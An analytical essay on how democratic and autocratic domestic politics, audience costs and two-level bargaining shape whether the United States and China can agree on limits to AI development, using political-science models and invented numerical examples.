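# Democracies, autocracies and deals that look weak: how domestic politics shapes negotiation over AI

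## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agreement is any understanding between governments on artificial intelligence (AI), from a joint statement to verified limits on development. The leaders who negotiate one have to satisfy people at home as well as the other government, and what those people can do to a leader depends on the political system. American voters can vote out a president or the president's party, while Xi Jinping, who heads both the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese state, faces no competitive election. According to one argument, this difference makes it harder for American leaders than for Chinese leaders to accept limits on AI. The argument is contested, and it combines claims about democracies in general, the United States in this decade, and how one-party states work.

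The consent of the United States and China matters most to any limit on AI. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that the two countries account for most of the world's advances in the field. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that they are also the dominant geopolitical powers, so each could bring its allies into an agreement.

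### The premises

1. Voters can remove a democratic leader, and they punish a leader who appears weak towards a foreign rival.
2. American politics is hawkish on China, meaning that it leans towards confrontation.
3. The leader of a one-party state faces no voters who could do the same.
4. An American leader therefore has less room than a Chinese leader to accept an AI agreement.
5. The one-party leader's freedom shrinks when elites and citizens lose faith in the rival.
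6. Both constraints, the democratic and the autocratic, shorten the life of an agreement.

Voters who want calm with a rival can punish a leader for turning down a deal, just as hawkish voters can punish one for accepting it. Elections are therefore an obstacle to agreement only when domestic politics is hawkish. The conclusion about American leaders applies only to the United States and China in one period, and it could stop holding if American opinion on China changed.

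For hawkish voters to constrain a president, they must also see a limit on AI as a concession to China. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how states might hold back in the competition over powerful AI, responds to the objection that American restraint would be an undue concession. It argues that the reason for restraint is the benefit to the United States, because a preventive war with a near-equal would be extremely harmful to the country. That may be correct, but an agreement can serve the country and still damage the leader who signs it, and the argument about hawkish voters concerns the damage to the leader.

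Being politically able to accept an agreement is also different from wanting to accept one. The six premises do not imply that Chinese leaders want limits on AI. A leader who faces no political constraints at home may still refuse a deal because it is bad for the country or because the other side cannot prove that it is complying.

*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) comes close to making the argument. Wang, a human rights researcher, expects American negotiators to bring the disagreements of an open democratic debate to AI talks. She expects Chinese negotiators to bring a more unified position, because the Chinese state has dismantled the organisations that could turn private worry into public pressure. But the American pressures Wang describes come largely from digital rights organisations, labour groups, environmental activists and parents, many of whom want tighter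 control of AI. Some of them might welcome an international limit. Wang's contrast implies that a president has less room to sign only if voters would also read the agreement as weakness towards China.

### Who can punish a leader

Electoral accountability is voters' power to keep or remove a leader in a competitive election. For example, voters can remove a first-term president at the next election for signing an unpopular treaty. They can hold a president in a final term accountable only indirectly, by voting against the party's candidates for Congress and the presidency.

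The domestic audience is the wider group of people at home whose approval a leader needs to stay in office or carry out a policy. It can include voters, legislators, party figures, officials and generals. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, so a sceptical senator belongs to a president's domestic audience even when the public is indifferent. All leaders have a domestic audience, including those who never face an election. Political scientists use the term "two-level game" for bargaining with this audience and a foreign government at the same time.

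In a one-party state, the audience members who matter most are usually the regime elites, meaning the senior party, military and state figures who can constrain or remove an autocrat. One of them is Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership body. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that rumour linked him to China's delegation for AI talks.

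A hawk favours confrontation with a rival, and a dove favours compromise. A senator who wants to end all sales of advanced chips to China is a hawk, and one who would allow some sales in return for Chinese promises on AI safety is a dove. The labels describe a person's stance towards the rival, not their view of AI. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls to keep the largest possible lead over China. McGuire also favours an agreement that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

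### Signing, terms and duration

Whether a leader can sign an agreement, on what terms, and whether it lasts are separate questions, though people often run them together. The same president may be free to sign a joint statement at any time, able to sign a binding limit only if China accepts much more inspection than it would like, and unable to stop a successor from abandoning either. The claim that American leaders have less room (premise 4) concerns signing and terms, while the claim that constraints at home shorten an agreement's life (premise 6) concerns duration. Evidence on one question does not settle the others. A quick signature does not show that a deal will last, and the collapse of a deal after ten years does not show that the leader who made it lacked support at the time.

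The three affect one another, most clearly in the exit clause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how a limit on AI should end separately from how states would agree to it. Finke expects states to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out, because their view of AI's risks and benefits is likely to change faster than their views in other fields. A right of withdrawal is one of the terms, and it makes both signing and leaving easier. A leader under pressure at home may therefore secure a signature by accepting a deal that is expected to end sooner, a trade-off that a count of signatures would miss.

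### The range of AI agreements

The least demanding kind of deal is the joint statement. A government that signs one gives up little more than the freedom to contradict it later without embarrassment. In 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side's policy depended on the other's. Each government already thought the restraint sensible for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. This category also includes the Bletchley Declaration, which both countries signed at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the American-led United Nations resolution on AI that China co-sponsored in 2024, both of which Siddiqui and colleagues describe. In November 2026, after President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent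 said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work.

A regular technical exchange would require slightly more of each government. MacCarthy and Schonander want American and Chinese specialists to compare methods for testing models and for reducing a short list of risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They insist that the exchange should not be a negotiation, so neither side would adopt a safety measure on condition that the other did. Each government would commit officials' time and disclose some of its methods, but would not have to change any policy.

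The next kind of agreement is a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American proposal of September 2026 left out controls on chip exports. By the end of that month the two governments had agreed to set up a channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for the channel and a dialogue "to exchange views", but do not restrict what either country may build. The disadvantage arises only when a government uses the channel. To report honestly, it has to tell its rival that a system has failed, perhaps inside a leading company or a military laboratory, and the rival may learn something about that government's capabilities from the report.

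Some steps reveal more than a channel does but fall short of a real limit. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander also cite, proposes that the two governments define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for now. Barnett suggests that the two states tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems are. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that the American government use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. None of these steps caps development, but a government that takes part gives the other side information that its military planners would value.

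At the costly end are verified limits on training, the process by which developers produce an AI model from data and computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted one in detail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their aim is to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely. Their draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses:

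- Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP are free of both.

The ceiling is low enough that the ban would have covered both the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which by their estimates took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which they estimate took about 5 × 10^24.

Inspectors can count operations only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft, nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia chips that together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to them. The draft also bans some research, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computing. States would check compliance by interviewing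 researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under an agreement, states would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer losses. Finke adds a loss of sovereignty. Barnett warns that major powers may find intrusive inspection politically unacceptable, especially at military sites that might house AI chips, though the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START arms treaties despite deep distrust.

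A deal to slow AI would require different sacrifices from China and America. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A freeze requires the leader to stop pulling away and the follower to stop catching up, and each can present its own sacrifice as the larger one.

Part of the cost is still unknown because the tools for checking compliance are immature. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), on-chip metering and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules do not yet meet the standard a treaty would need. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, also say the science of verification is at an early stage. They add that even the American companies in favour of slowing down have not yet agreed whether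 to measure a model's capabilities, the computing power a developer uses, or how the developer divides resources between selling current models and building new ones.

### Why the cost of an agreement matters for testing the argument

The argument is about leaders who fear being punished for making concessions. If an agreement requires no concessions, leaders will sign it whether or not they fear voters, so signing reveals very little about them.

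Suppose, using invented numbers, that a joint statement requires nothing of its signers, and that a leader whom voters constrain would sign it 90 times in 100 and an unconstrained leader 95 times in 100. Seeing a signature should then multiply an observer's odds that the leader is unconstrained by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is almost no change. Now suppose that for a verified training limit the figures are 10 in 100 and 40 in 100. A signature then multiplies the odds by four. An American president who accepted burdensome limits without political damage at home would be a serious problem for the argument, while any number of joint statements would barely affect it. Refusing to sign even a statement that requires nothing would be stronger evidence than signing it, since a leader who refuses presumably fears something other than its content.

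Refusals of burdensome limits need more careful interpretation. With the same invented figures, a refusal shifts the odds towards a constrained leader by only 0.90/0.60, a factor of 1.5, because an unconstrained leader would also refuse more often than not. Such a leader may doubt that AI is dangerous enough to justify the sacrifice, or may not trust the inspection methods. The comparison between these two countries is also confounded because the democracy is ahead in the technology. If Washington refused a freeze that Beijing was willing to discuss, the cause could be American elections or the American lead, and an autocracy with the same lead might also refuse. Separating these explanations requires evidence about who objected, what reasons they gave in private and in public, and whether the leader offered them something in return for their support.

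## How limits at home change what can be agreed abroad

A leader with a demanding domestic audience can sign fewer deals than one without, but may get better terms in those that remain. The political scientist Robert Putnam explained both effects in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), which set out his model of negotiation as a two-level game.

### Two tables and a win-set

Putnam describes each leader as sitting at two tables. The foreign leader and that leader's diplomats sit across the international table, while interest groups and the leader's own political advisers are among those at the domestic table. A concession that makes sense at one table may be ruinous at the other, so the leader has to find a single text that works at both.

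Putnam divides international negotiation into two stages. Negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and then each domestic audience accepts or rejects it. The stages overlap in practice, because leaders consult people at home before they travel, and talks can collapse because everyone expects a rejection. "Ratification" here covers any process by which people at home endorse an agreement or carry it out, such as a Senate vote or a trade union's decision to cooperate with an austerity programme. The process need not be democratic; in 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty, under the prevailing reading of the country's constitution.

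The domestic audience cannot change the text without reopening the talks, so it has to compare the deal with no deal rather than with the deal it wanted. The leader's win-set is all the agreements the audience would accept over no deal. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

Suppose the United States and China are dividing a fixed allowance of AI computing. The president would accept any American share of 50 percent or more, and China's leader would accept any American share of 70 percent or less. If nobody else has a say, any share from 50 to 70 percent is possible, and meeting in the middle would give the United States 60 percent. These numbers are invented, and real negotiators might not settle in the middle.

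If the American audience rejects anything below 65, the range shrinks to 65–70 and the even split rises to 67.5, so the constraint at home gets the president a better deal. But if the audience demands 75, no deal is possible, even though both leaders would have signed at any figure between 50 and 70. Putnam's example is the long negotiation between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands. One side or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons before the two countries went to war.

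These numbers are calculated from the bottom of the range, L, and the top, U. L is the higher of the president's own minimum and the American audience's minimum. U is the lower of the Chinese leader's own maximum and the Chinese elites' maximum. A deal is possible when L is no greater than U, and the even split is (L + U)/2.

The rule should include leaders' own limits because a leader can veto a deal that the audience would accept. Putnam cites evidence that about 80 per cent of the American public and Senate favoured the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could have accepted them. President Woodrow Wilson refused the reservations, and the treaty failed.

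### What sets the size of a win-set

The less people at home fear having no deal, the more they demand from one. Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains, because most of their citizens lose little when talks fail. People disagree about how bad it would be to have no deal on AI. A senator who expects an unrestrained race to end in disaster might settle for an American share of 55, while one who expects the United States to win the race might hold out for 75.

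It also matters whether people at home disagree about the direction of a deal or only about how hard to push. Nobody in the American audience wants a smaller American share of computing. Hawks and doves differ only in how far they would risk the talks to get a larger share. When people disagree only about how hard to push, strong hawks make agreement harder.

Other issues divide people at home in ways that can help governments reach a deal. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. Putnam found that in each government a powerful minority already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, publicly resisted a stimulus he privately favoured, then let the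 other leaders push him into it.

An AI limit could work in a similar way. An international commitment might bring in rules that the labour groups and parents whom Wang describes could not win in Congress alone. But those groups would probably be better off if Beijing kept quiet about the commitment. Putnam thinks pressure from an adversary is more likely to cause a backlash than pressure from an ally.

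Institutions change the size of the win-set even when opinions stay the same. If all 100 senators were lined up from the most willing to the least, the 51st might accept an American share as low as 58, while the 67th might accept nothing below 65. An agreement that needs a simple majority could pass at 58, but a treaty, which needs two-thirds, would need at least 65. Putnam concludes that the American separation of powers strengthens American negotiators but leaves less scope for cooperation and makes foreign governments warier of dealing with them.

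Leaders can also enlarge their own win-sets. Carter's White House offered public works projects and other inducements to wavering senators to get the Panama Canal Treaty ratified. Putnam points out that the value of such a favour depends on how much it raises the chance of ratification, so the best target is an undecided legislator. The same holds for concessions from abroad. If the undecided senators worry most about the theft of American AI models, a Chinese promise on theft could do more for a deal than several extra points of computing.

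### Promises a leader cannot keep

Studies of cooperation between states usually focus on cheating, where a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so. Putnam calls this voluntary defection and distinguishes it from involuntary defection, where the leader wants to keep the agreement but the domestic audience blocks it. If the two leaders sign at 60 and the Senate then insists on 65, the president has defected involuntarily. Better inspection of data centres would not prevent this. Beijing may also be unable to tell the two kinds of defection apart, since a president who regretted the deal could blame the Senate for its failure.

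Involuntary defection requires uncertainty, because negotiators who knew what the Senate would accept would not send it a deal it would reject. Leaders can misjudge even their own legislatures. In February 2003 the Turkish parliament allowed American teams to modernise ports and airports for a planned troop deployment. Negotiators on both sides took this as a sign that parliament would also admit the troops, but in March it refused.

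The fear of such a failure leads the other side to demand more before it agrees to a deal. If China's gain is the number of points by which the American share falls below 70, a deal at 60 gives Beijing 10 points. If the Senate has only an even chance of approving that deal, the expected gain is 5. To expect the same 10 points that a certain deal at 60 would bring, Beijing would need the American share to fall to 50, since half of 20 is 10. But senators who might reject 60 are even more likely to reject 50, so compensating Beijing for the risk of rejection increases that risk, unless the president can offer the compensation in some other form.

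Congress has sometimes dealt with this problem by limiting its own freedom. In the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to give up a customs rule, but Congress refused to abolish it, which gave other governments reason to doubt American promises. A 1974 law therefore guaranteed that Congress would vote on the next trade agreement as a whole, without amendments.

### Schelling's paradox

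Being unable to give way can also help a negotiator. Three decades before Putnam, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength", because the other side must then choose between conceding and getting nothing.

Schelling illustrated the point with a house worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who understands this and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all has to accept $16,000. He thought that Congress could serve the same purpose as the bet. An executive that negotiates under a law it cannot change in time has a firm position, and foreign governments can see this.

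In the computing example, the president's share rises with the American audience's demand until that demand reaches 70, the most China's leader would ever concede. At 71 there is no deal. The president does not know exactly where China's limit lies, and so cannot be sure whether a stronger demand at home would improve the deal or prevent it.

Schelling remarked that democratic and totalitarian governments may differ in their ability to bind themselves through public opinion, but he did not say which does it better. Putnam argued that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less able to claim credibly that domestic politics rules out a bad deal. If American leaders have less room to concede than Chinese leaders, American negotiators can be expected to sign fewer AI agreements but get better terms in those they sign. Chinese negotiators would have a reason to deny that their leader is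 free to concede.

An autocracy negotiating with a democracy could also ask for secrecy. Public opinion binds a leader only if the public can see the offer and the outcome, and Schelling expected a government that doesn't answer to a public at home to try to keep the other side's public from seeing them. Much of an agreement on military AI would probably be secret anyway, so a president would be less able to cite voters' opposition as a reason to refuse concessions.

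### Constraints on both sides

Suppose next that Chinese elites refuse any American share above 60. If the American audience has no demands beyond the president's own, the range becomes 50–60 and the even split falls from 60 to 55, so the constraint now helps China. The table shows how the outcome changes as the American audience becomes more demanding.

| Lowest American share the American audience accepts | China accepts up to 70 | China accepts up to 60 |
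|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50–70, split at 60 | 50–60, split at 55 |
| 55 | 55–70, split at 62.5 | 55–60, split at 57.5 |
| 65 | 65–70, split at 67.5 | No deal |
| 75 | No deal | No deal |

An American audience that demands 65 helps the president when China's leader is unconstrained at home, but prevents any deal when Chinese elites are firm. Earlier formal models had generally constrained only one side. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, analysed a model that constrains both. When one negotiator's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the more constrained negotiator does better than if neither were constrained, and the other does worse.

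The example makes the paradox look stronger than it is because it has only one issue, so a demand for a larger American share can exclude only deals that are bad for the United States. Real agreements cover several issues, and Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that a small win-set may exclude good outcomes along with bad ones. If senators refused all foreign inspection of American data centres, for instance, they might rule out a deal that gave the United States 68 per cent of the computing in return for inspections.

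Humphreys also questions the assumption that ratifiers only compare a deal with the status quo. Legislators can reject an acceptable deal because they expect a better one later. In his model, a rejection reopens the talks, and the need for ratification then generally helps the negotiator, even when the ratifiers would prefer any deal to none. The exceptions are extreme cases in which negotiators are very impatient and what they are bargaining over is hard to divide. This suggests that senators who privately want an AI agreement could still strengthen a president's bargaining position, if there were time for another round of talks. If both governments thought AI was advancing too fast to wait, the advantage would shrink.

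### Doubt and exaggeration

So far each side has known the other's limit. Suppose instead that China's leader, who can accept up to 70, must make a final offer without knowing whether the American audience demands 65 or would accept 50. An offer of 65 is sure to succeed and gains him 5 points. An offer of 50 gains him 20 points, but only if the audience would accept it. If p is the probability that the audience demands 65, the low offer has an expected gain of 20(1 − p), which is more than 5 whenever p is below 0.75.

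A president who truthfully says that the Senate insists on 65 therefore gets no deal unless Beijing is at least 75 per cent sure that this is true. If Beijing is less sure, both sides miss a deal that would have benefited them at any figure between 65 and 70. A president with no such constraint also has good reason to make the claim, because a believed bluff raises Beijing's offer from 50 to 65. Beijing knows this, so the claim alone should hardly change its estimate.

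American negotiators can make the matching mistake. Suppose that the president, who would accept 50, makes the final offer and does not know whether Chinese elites would stop at 60 or go to 70. Asking for 60 gains 10 points for certain, while asking for 70 gains 20 points if the elites are flexible. If the president thinks flexibility more likely than not, asking for 70 is the better gamble, but the talks fail if the elites really do stop at 60. Foreigners' doubts about an autocrat's claims of domestic limits therefore hurt autocrats whose elites really are firm, because the other side will keep asking for too much.

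Both leaders can also exaggerate at the same time. If the president insists on 65 and China's leader on no more than 60, and neither can back down in public, they fail to reach a deal even though both would have accepted anything within a 20-point range. Schelling compared this to two people bargaining by post who each sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. In Tarar's model, incomplete information can produce the opposite of what the paradox predicts.

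Negotiators have found ways to convince the other side that their limits at home are real. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to meet Chancellor Schmidt, and then explained his own political problems to Schmidt at length. According to Putnam, this persuaded Schmidt that Congress would never accept immediate decontrol of oil prices but that decontrol by 1981 was possible. Carter needed to convey both points, because a president who proves only that the Senate is difficult gives the other side a reason to stop negotiating. Putnam also mentions the riskier method of submitting a trial agreement for ratification and letting it fail.

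Historical cases suggest that the tactic can work. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. In the 1954 talks over Trieste, a weak Italian government warned that it could lose an election without some gain there, and the British negotiator recalled that this warning nearly always worked. Meunier and colleagues studied trade talks between the European Union and the United States, and they attribute the EU's frequent successes to the bargaining power its unusual institutions give its negotiators.

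Cases like these are weak evidence of how often the tactic works, because people remember a successful excuse more readily than a deal that never happened. Governments also tend to misjudge one another's politics. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn usually misread domestic politics abroad, and that most American officials did not recognize Schmidt's strategy.

### When the constraint is an election

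Few international agreements go through formal ratification, and a president could make many AI agreements without a Senate vote. Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, therefore model a leader who fears voters instead. A foreign power asks the leader for a concession of one-third or two-thirds in return for cooperation. The leader's country then holds an election, and the winner may try to renegotiate. Each leader's payoff is the value of cooperation minus the square of the concession. Cooperation is worth 1/2 to a dovish leader and 1/4 to a hawkish one. A concession of two-thirds subtracts 4/9, so the dove would still gain slightly and the hawk would lose.

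The hawk, unlike the dove, can therefore credibly threaten to abandon a two-thirds deal after the election and renegotiate the concession down to zero. Both would rather stay in a one-third deal than leave it, so that deal survives whoever wins.

Whether elections help the country's bargaining position depends on how voters judge their leaders. If voters are hawkish and judge the dove on the deal already signed, they will punish a two-thirds concession, so a dove who values office enough will refuse it, much as Schelling would predict. The foreign power is also less likely to ask for that much, because the deal would help the hawk win. If voters are dovish and reward any agreement, the leader agrees to that concession more readily and the foreign power asks for it more often.

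Voters who look ahead favour the hawk because the hawk can renegotiate, and a fair deal before the election would remove that advantage. A hawk in office may therefore reject a one-third deal that benefits both countries. Melnick and Smith also find conditions in which the hawk signs the worse deal and plans to get out of it after winning the election, though they think this is less plausible in practice.

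### Invoking Congress

A president might tell Beijing that Congress will never accept a modest offer. Clare (2014), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, gives a reason to think this could work. He argues that adversaries prefer to face doves in future negotiations, so they concede more to a dove whom hawks might replace, to help keep the dove in office. His empirical results support this argument, showing that doves were more likely than hawks to extract critical concessions. Clare attributes this to bargaining leverage rather than a conciliatory temperament.

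The computing example shows why Beijing might make a larger concession. Suppose the president would lose the next election after a deal at 60, and the hawkish successor would force the American share up to 68. China would gain 10 points before the election and 2 afterwards, a total of 12. If a deal at 63 would keep the president in office and last through both periods, China would gain 7 points in each, a total of 14. Beijing would therefore do better to concede the extra three points, and the same would be true of any such deal below 64.

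In Clare's mechanism Beijing concedes because it fears who will govern next, whereas in Schelling's it concedes because Congress would block the present deal. A president who invokes Congress may be relying on either. Clare's works only if the president is visibly more dovish than the opposition, since a president as hawkish as Congress cannot warn of anyone worse. Chinese officials must also believe that a concession would change the election result. If the president is in a final term, Beijing could at most help the president's party keep the office.

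In Melnick and Smith's model, a foreign power often prefers to wait out an imminent election and bargain with the winner. Concessions of the kind Clare describes are therefore more plausible early in a presidential term than in its last months.

Contrary to Clare's assumption, Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that foreign governments prefer to deal with a hawk when the leader has to answer to voters, because a hawk is better able to win support at home for an agreement. If so, Beijing might concede less to a dovish president who warns that Congress could reject a deal, and take the warning as proof that the president cannot deliver.

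## What makes a deal look weak

According to premise 1, voters punish a leader who appears weak towards a foreign rival. Researchers have tested several versions of this claim, which differ in what the leader has done to appear weak. A president who signs a limit on AI with China could face any of five complaints:

- The president backed down from a public threat or vow.
- The president settled for less than the United States first demanded.
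- The United States is cooperating and China is not.
- The president does not seem to be a strong leader.
- The deal was China's idea.

A president can avoid some of these complaints by not making vows, or by making sure that American diplomats propose the deal. Other complaints could follow almost any concession to a rival.

### Backing down from a threat

An audience cost is the domestic penalty a leader faces for making a public threat or commitment and then backing down. The political scientist James Fearon built a model of international crises around this penalty in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In the model, two governments confront each other in public, and each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The audience cost of backing down rises as the confrontation goes on.

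Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that Fearon distinguished the audience cost from the loss of whatever is in dispute. That loss is the same whether the leader gives way on the first day or the last. The audience cost is added to it only because the leader made a threat or a show of force.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a president would lose 5 points by conceding an island and 8 by fighting for it. The president would concede, and a rival who knows this has no reason to give way. If the president then makes a public threat and would lose another 4 points by abandoning it, conceding would mean losing 9 points, so fighting becomes the better choice. A rival who wants to avoid a war now has a reason to back down.

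Fearon treated audience costs as an advantage for democracies. Voters can punish an elected leader for bluffing, so foreign governments should take that leader's threats more seriously. He expected democracies to bluff less and prevail more often in crises. He also warned that two leaders can end up at war if both commit themselves before they know which is more determined.

The same mechanism makes it harder to concede. Suppose an AI limit would be worth 3 points to a president, even after subtracting the political damage from conceding, but the president has vowed never to accept one. If breaking the vow takes away another 4 points, signing leaves the president 1 point worse off than refusing. Like the bet in Schelling's house example, the vow helps only if the other side still has something to concede. If the penalty grows each time the vow is repeated, as it grows with escalation in Fearon's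 model, a president who spends a year promising to win the AI race will find it harder to sign at the end of the year than at the beginning.

Fearon assumed that voters punish leaders who bluff. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested this assumption with survey experiments. In the basic version of such experiments, some respondents read about a president who stays out of a foreign conflict from the start, and others read about a president who threatens to intervene and then does not. Since neither president sends troops, the threat must explain any difference in approval. Tomz found audience costs under a wide range of conditions, and they increased with the level of escalation.

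But a penalty for backing down does not by itself make a threat believable. Trager and Vavreck (2011) pointed out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz had not compared this penalty with the political cost of going to war. A president whose voters dislike a bluff but dislike a war even more will still back down. Trager and Vavreck ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. An analysis of AI negotiations needs the same comparison, between the votes a president would lose by signing a limit and those the president would lose by refusing.

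### Do voters care about consistency?

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found hardly any audience costs when they examined crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Indian War and the Iran hostage crisis.

Leaders rarely make threats so clear that they cannot back down. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no case of a threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders usually warned of unspecified "grave consequences" and left themselves excuses. A leader who wants to retreat can argue that the threat did not cover what the opponent did, that a limited measure such as an Olympic boycott has fulfilled it, or that the response will come later by other means.

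Snyder and Borghard also found that voters care more about a policy's results than about whether the leader's actions matched the leader's words. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs played a secondary part in a few crises, but the public in those cases was already hawkish and had often pressed for the threat, so it is hard to tell whether voters were angry about the unfulfilled threat or the soft policy.

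The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion. He examined a dozen great-power crises and found no evidence of audience costs, according to the encyclopedia entry *Audience cost*. Fearon had cited one of them, the Agadir crisis of 1911, as a prominent example of a leader incurring such costs. Brutger (2020) recounts the crisis in the appendix to *The Power of Compromise*. Germany had sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir, and the British minister David Lloyd George warned in a public speech that Britain would not stand aside and be humiliated. The London *Times* printed the whole speech and endorsed it. By September the British government had dropped its hard line and was trying to reduce anti-British feeling in Germany. The settlement gave Germany land in the Congo and France a protectorate in Morocco. British voters did not punish the government for softening its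 position, and Trachtenberg thought standing firm would have hurt it politically.

Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who know voters punish bluffs will avoid bluffing, so historians will find few bluffs for voters to punish. But Snyder and Borghard would also expect few bluffs, since they think leaders avoid empty threats because such threats are bad policy. To separate the two explanations, historians have to look at what leaders said in private about their reasons. Snyder and Borghard looked for that kind of evidence, so the selection argument is only a partial reply to them.

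Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher, rather than the leader, decides who bluffs. But they have their own weakness because, as Ryan Brutger notes, surveys are the setting most likely to reveal audience costs. Respondents read about the threat and the retreat within moments of each other, and nobody offers them an excuse for the change.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, Slantchev (2006) derives audience costs from voters' wish to punish bad policy. Voters know less than the government does, so they rely on the opposition and the media to learn whether a policy was good. On this view, a retreat hurts a leader when it convinces voters that the policy was a mistake. That fits Snyder and Borghard's evidence that publics care about the substance of policy, and it still means that abandoning a public commitment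 can hurt a leader.

What the leader gets in return also matters. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, which estimates a model of repeated disputes, argues that a country may accept a large audience cost today only if it expects a stable peace afterwards. For AI, this suggests that a president would be more willing to break a vow in exchange for a lasting limit than for one that is easy to leave.

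All these theories assume that officials pay attention to public opinion. *Atomic Responsiveness* (2025), a survey experiment whose participants included sitting members of the British Parliament, reports that public opinion can both enable and constrain what such politicians favour. The experiment concerned the use of nuclear weapons, so it supports the general claim that officials listen to voters but provides little evidence about concessions.

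The critics' case is persuasive for vague promises about AI but less so for precise ones. A president who has promised to "win the AI race" can sign a limit and say that it preserves the American lead, but one who has promised never to let Chinese inspectors into an American data centre has no such excuse. Even a president who has promised nothing may look weak for signing a limit. Snyder and Borghard cite Schelling's remark about the game of chicken, that anyone who publicly declines an invitation to play has already played. If newspapers describe AI as a race with China, voters may think a president who signs a limit has dropped out of it.

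### Settling for less

Negotiators usually demand more than they expect to get. If voters treated every step down from the opening demand as a retreat, elected leaders could hardly negotiate in public. Brutger tested whether voters react this way in four survey experiments, three on military crises and one on an investment dispute.

In the military scenario, one country invades another and the American president threatens to push the invader out. Some respondents then read that the president did nothing and the invader took 20 per cent of the disputed territory. Others read that the parties agreed a settlement in which the invader kept 20 per cent. In both versions the president backs down from the same threat and the invader gets the same amount of land, so only the settlement differs.

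In two experiments, a negotiated settlement after a failed threat raised approval of the president. The share of respondents who approved was 14.9 percentage points higher with a settlement than without one in an experiment with 604 Americans, and 14.4 points higher in another with 1,204. Respondents in the larger experiment read that the attacker had stopped its invasion, which might have made the settlement look better, but the smaller experiment left that detail out and got almost the same result. In the larger experiment, respondents' views of the damage to the president's reputation accounted for 58 per cent of the effect. Voters apparently worry about a president's reputation after a failed threat, and a settlement relieves much of that worry.

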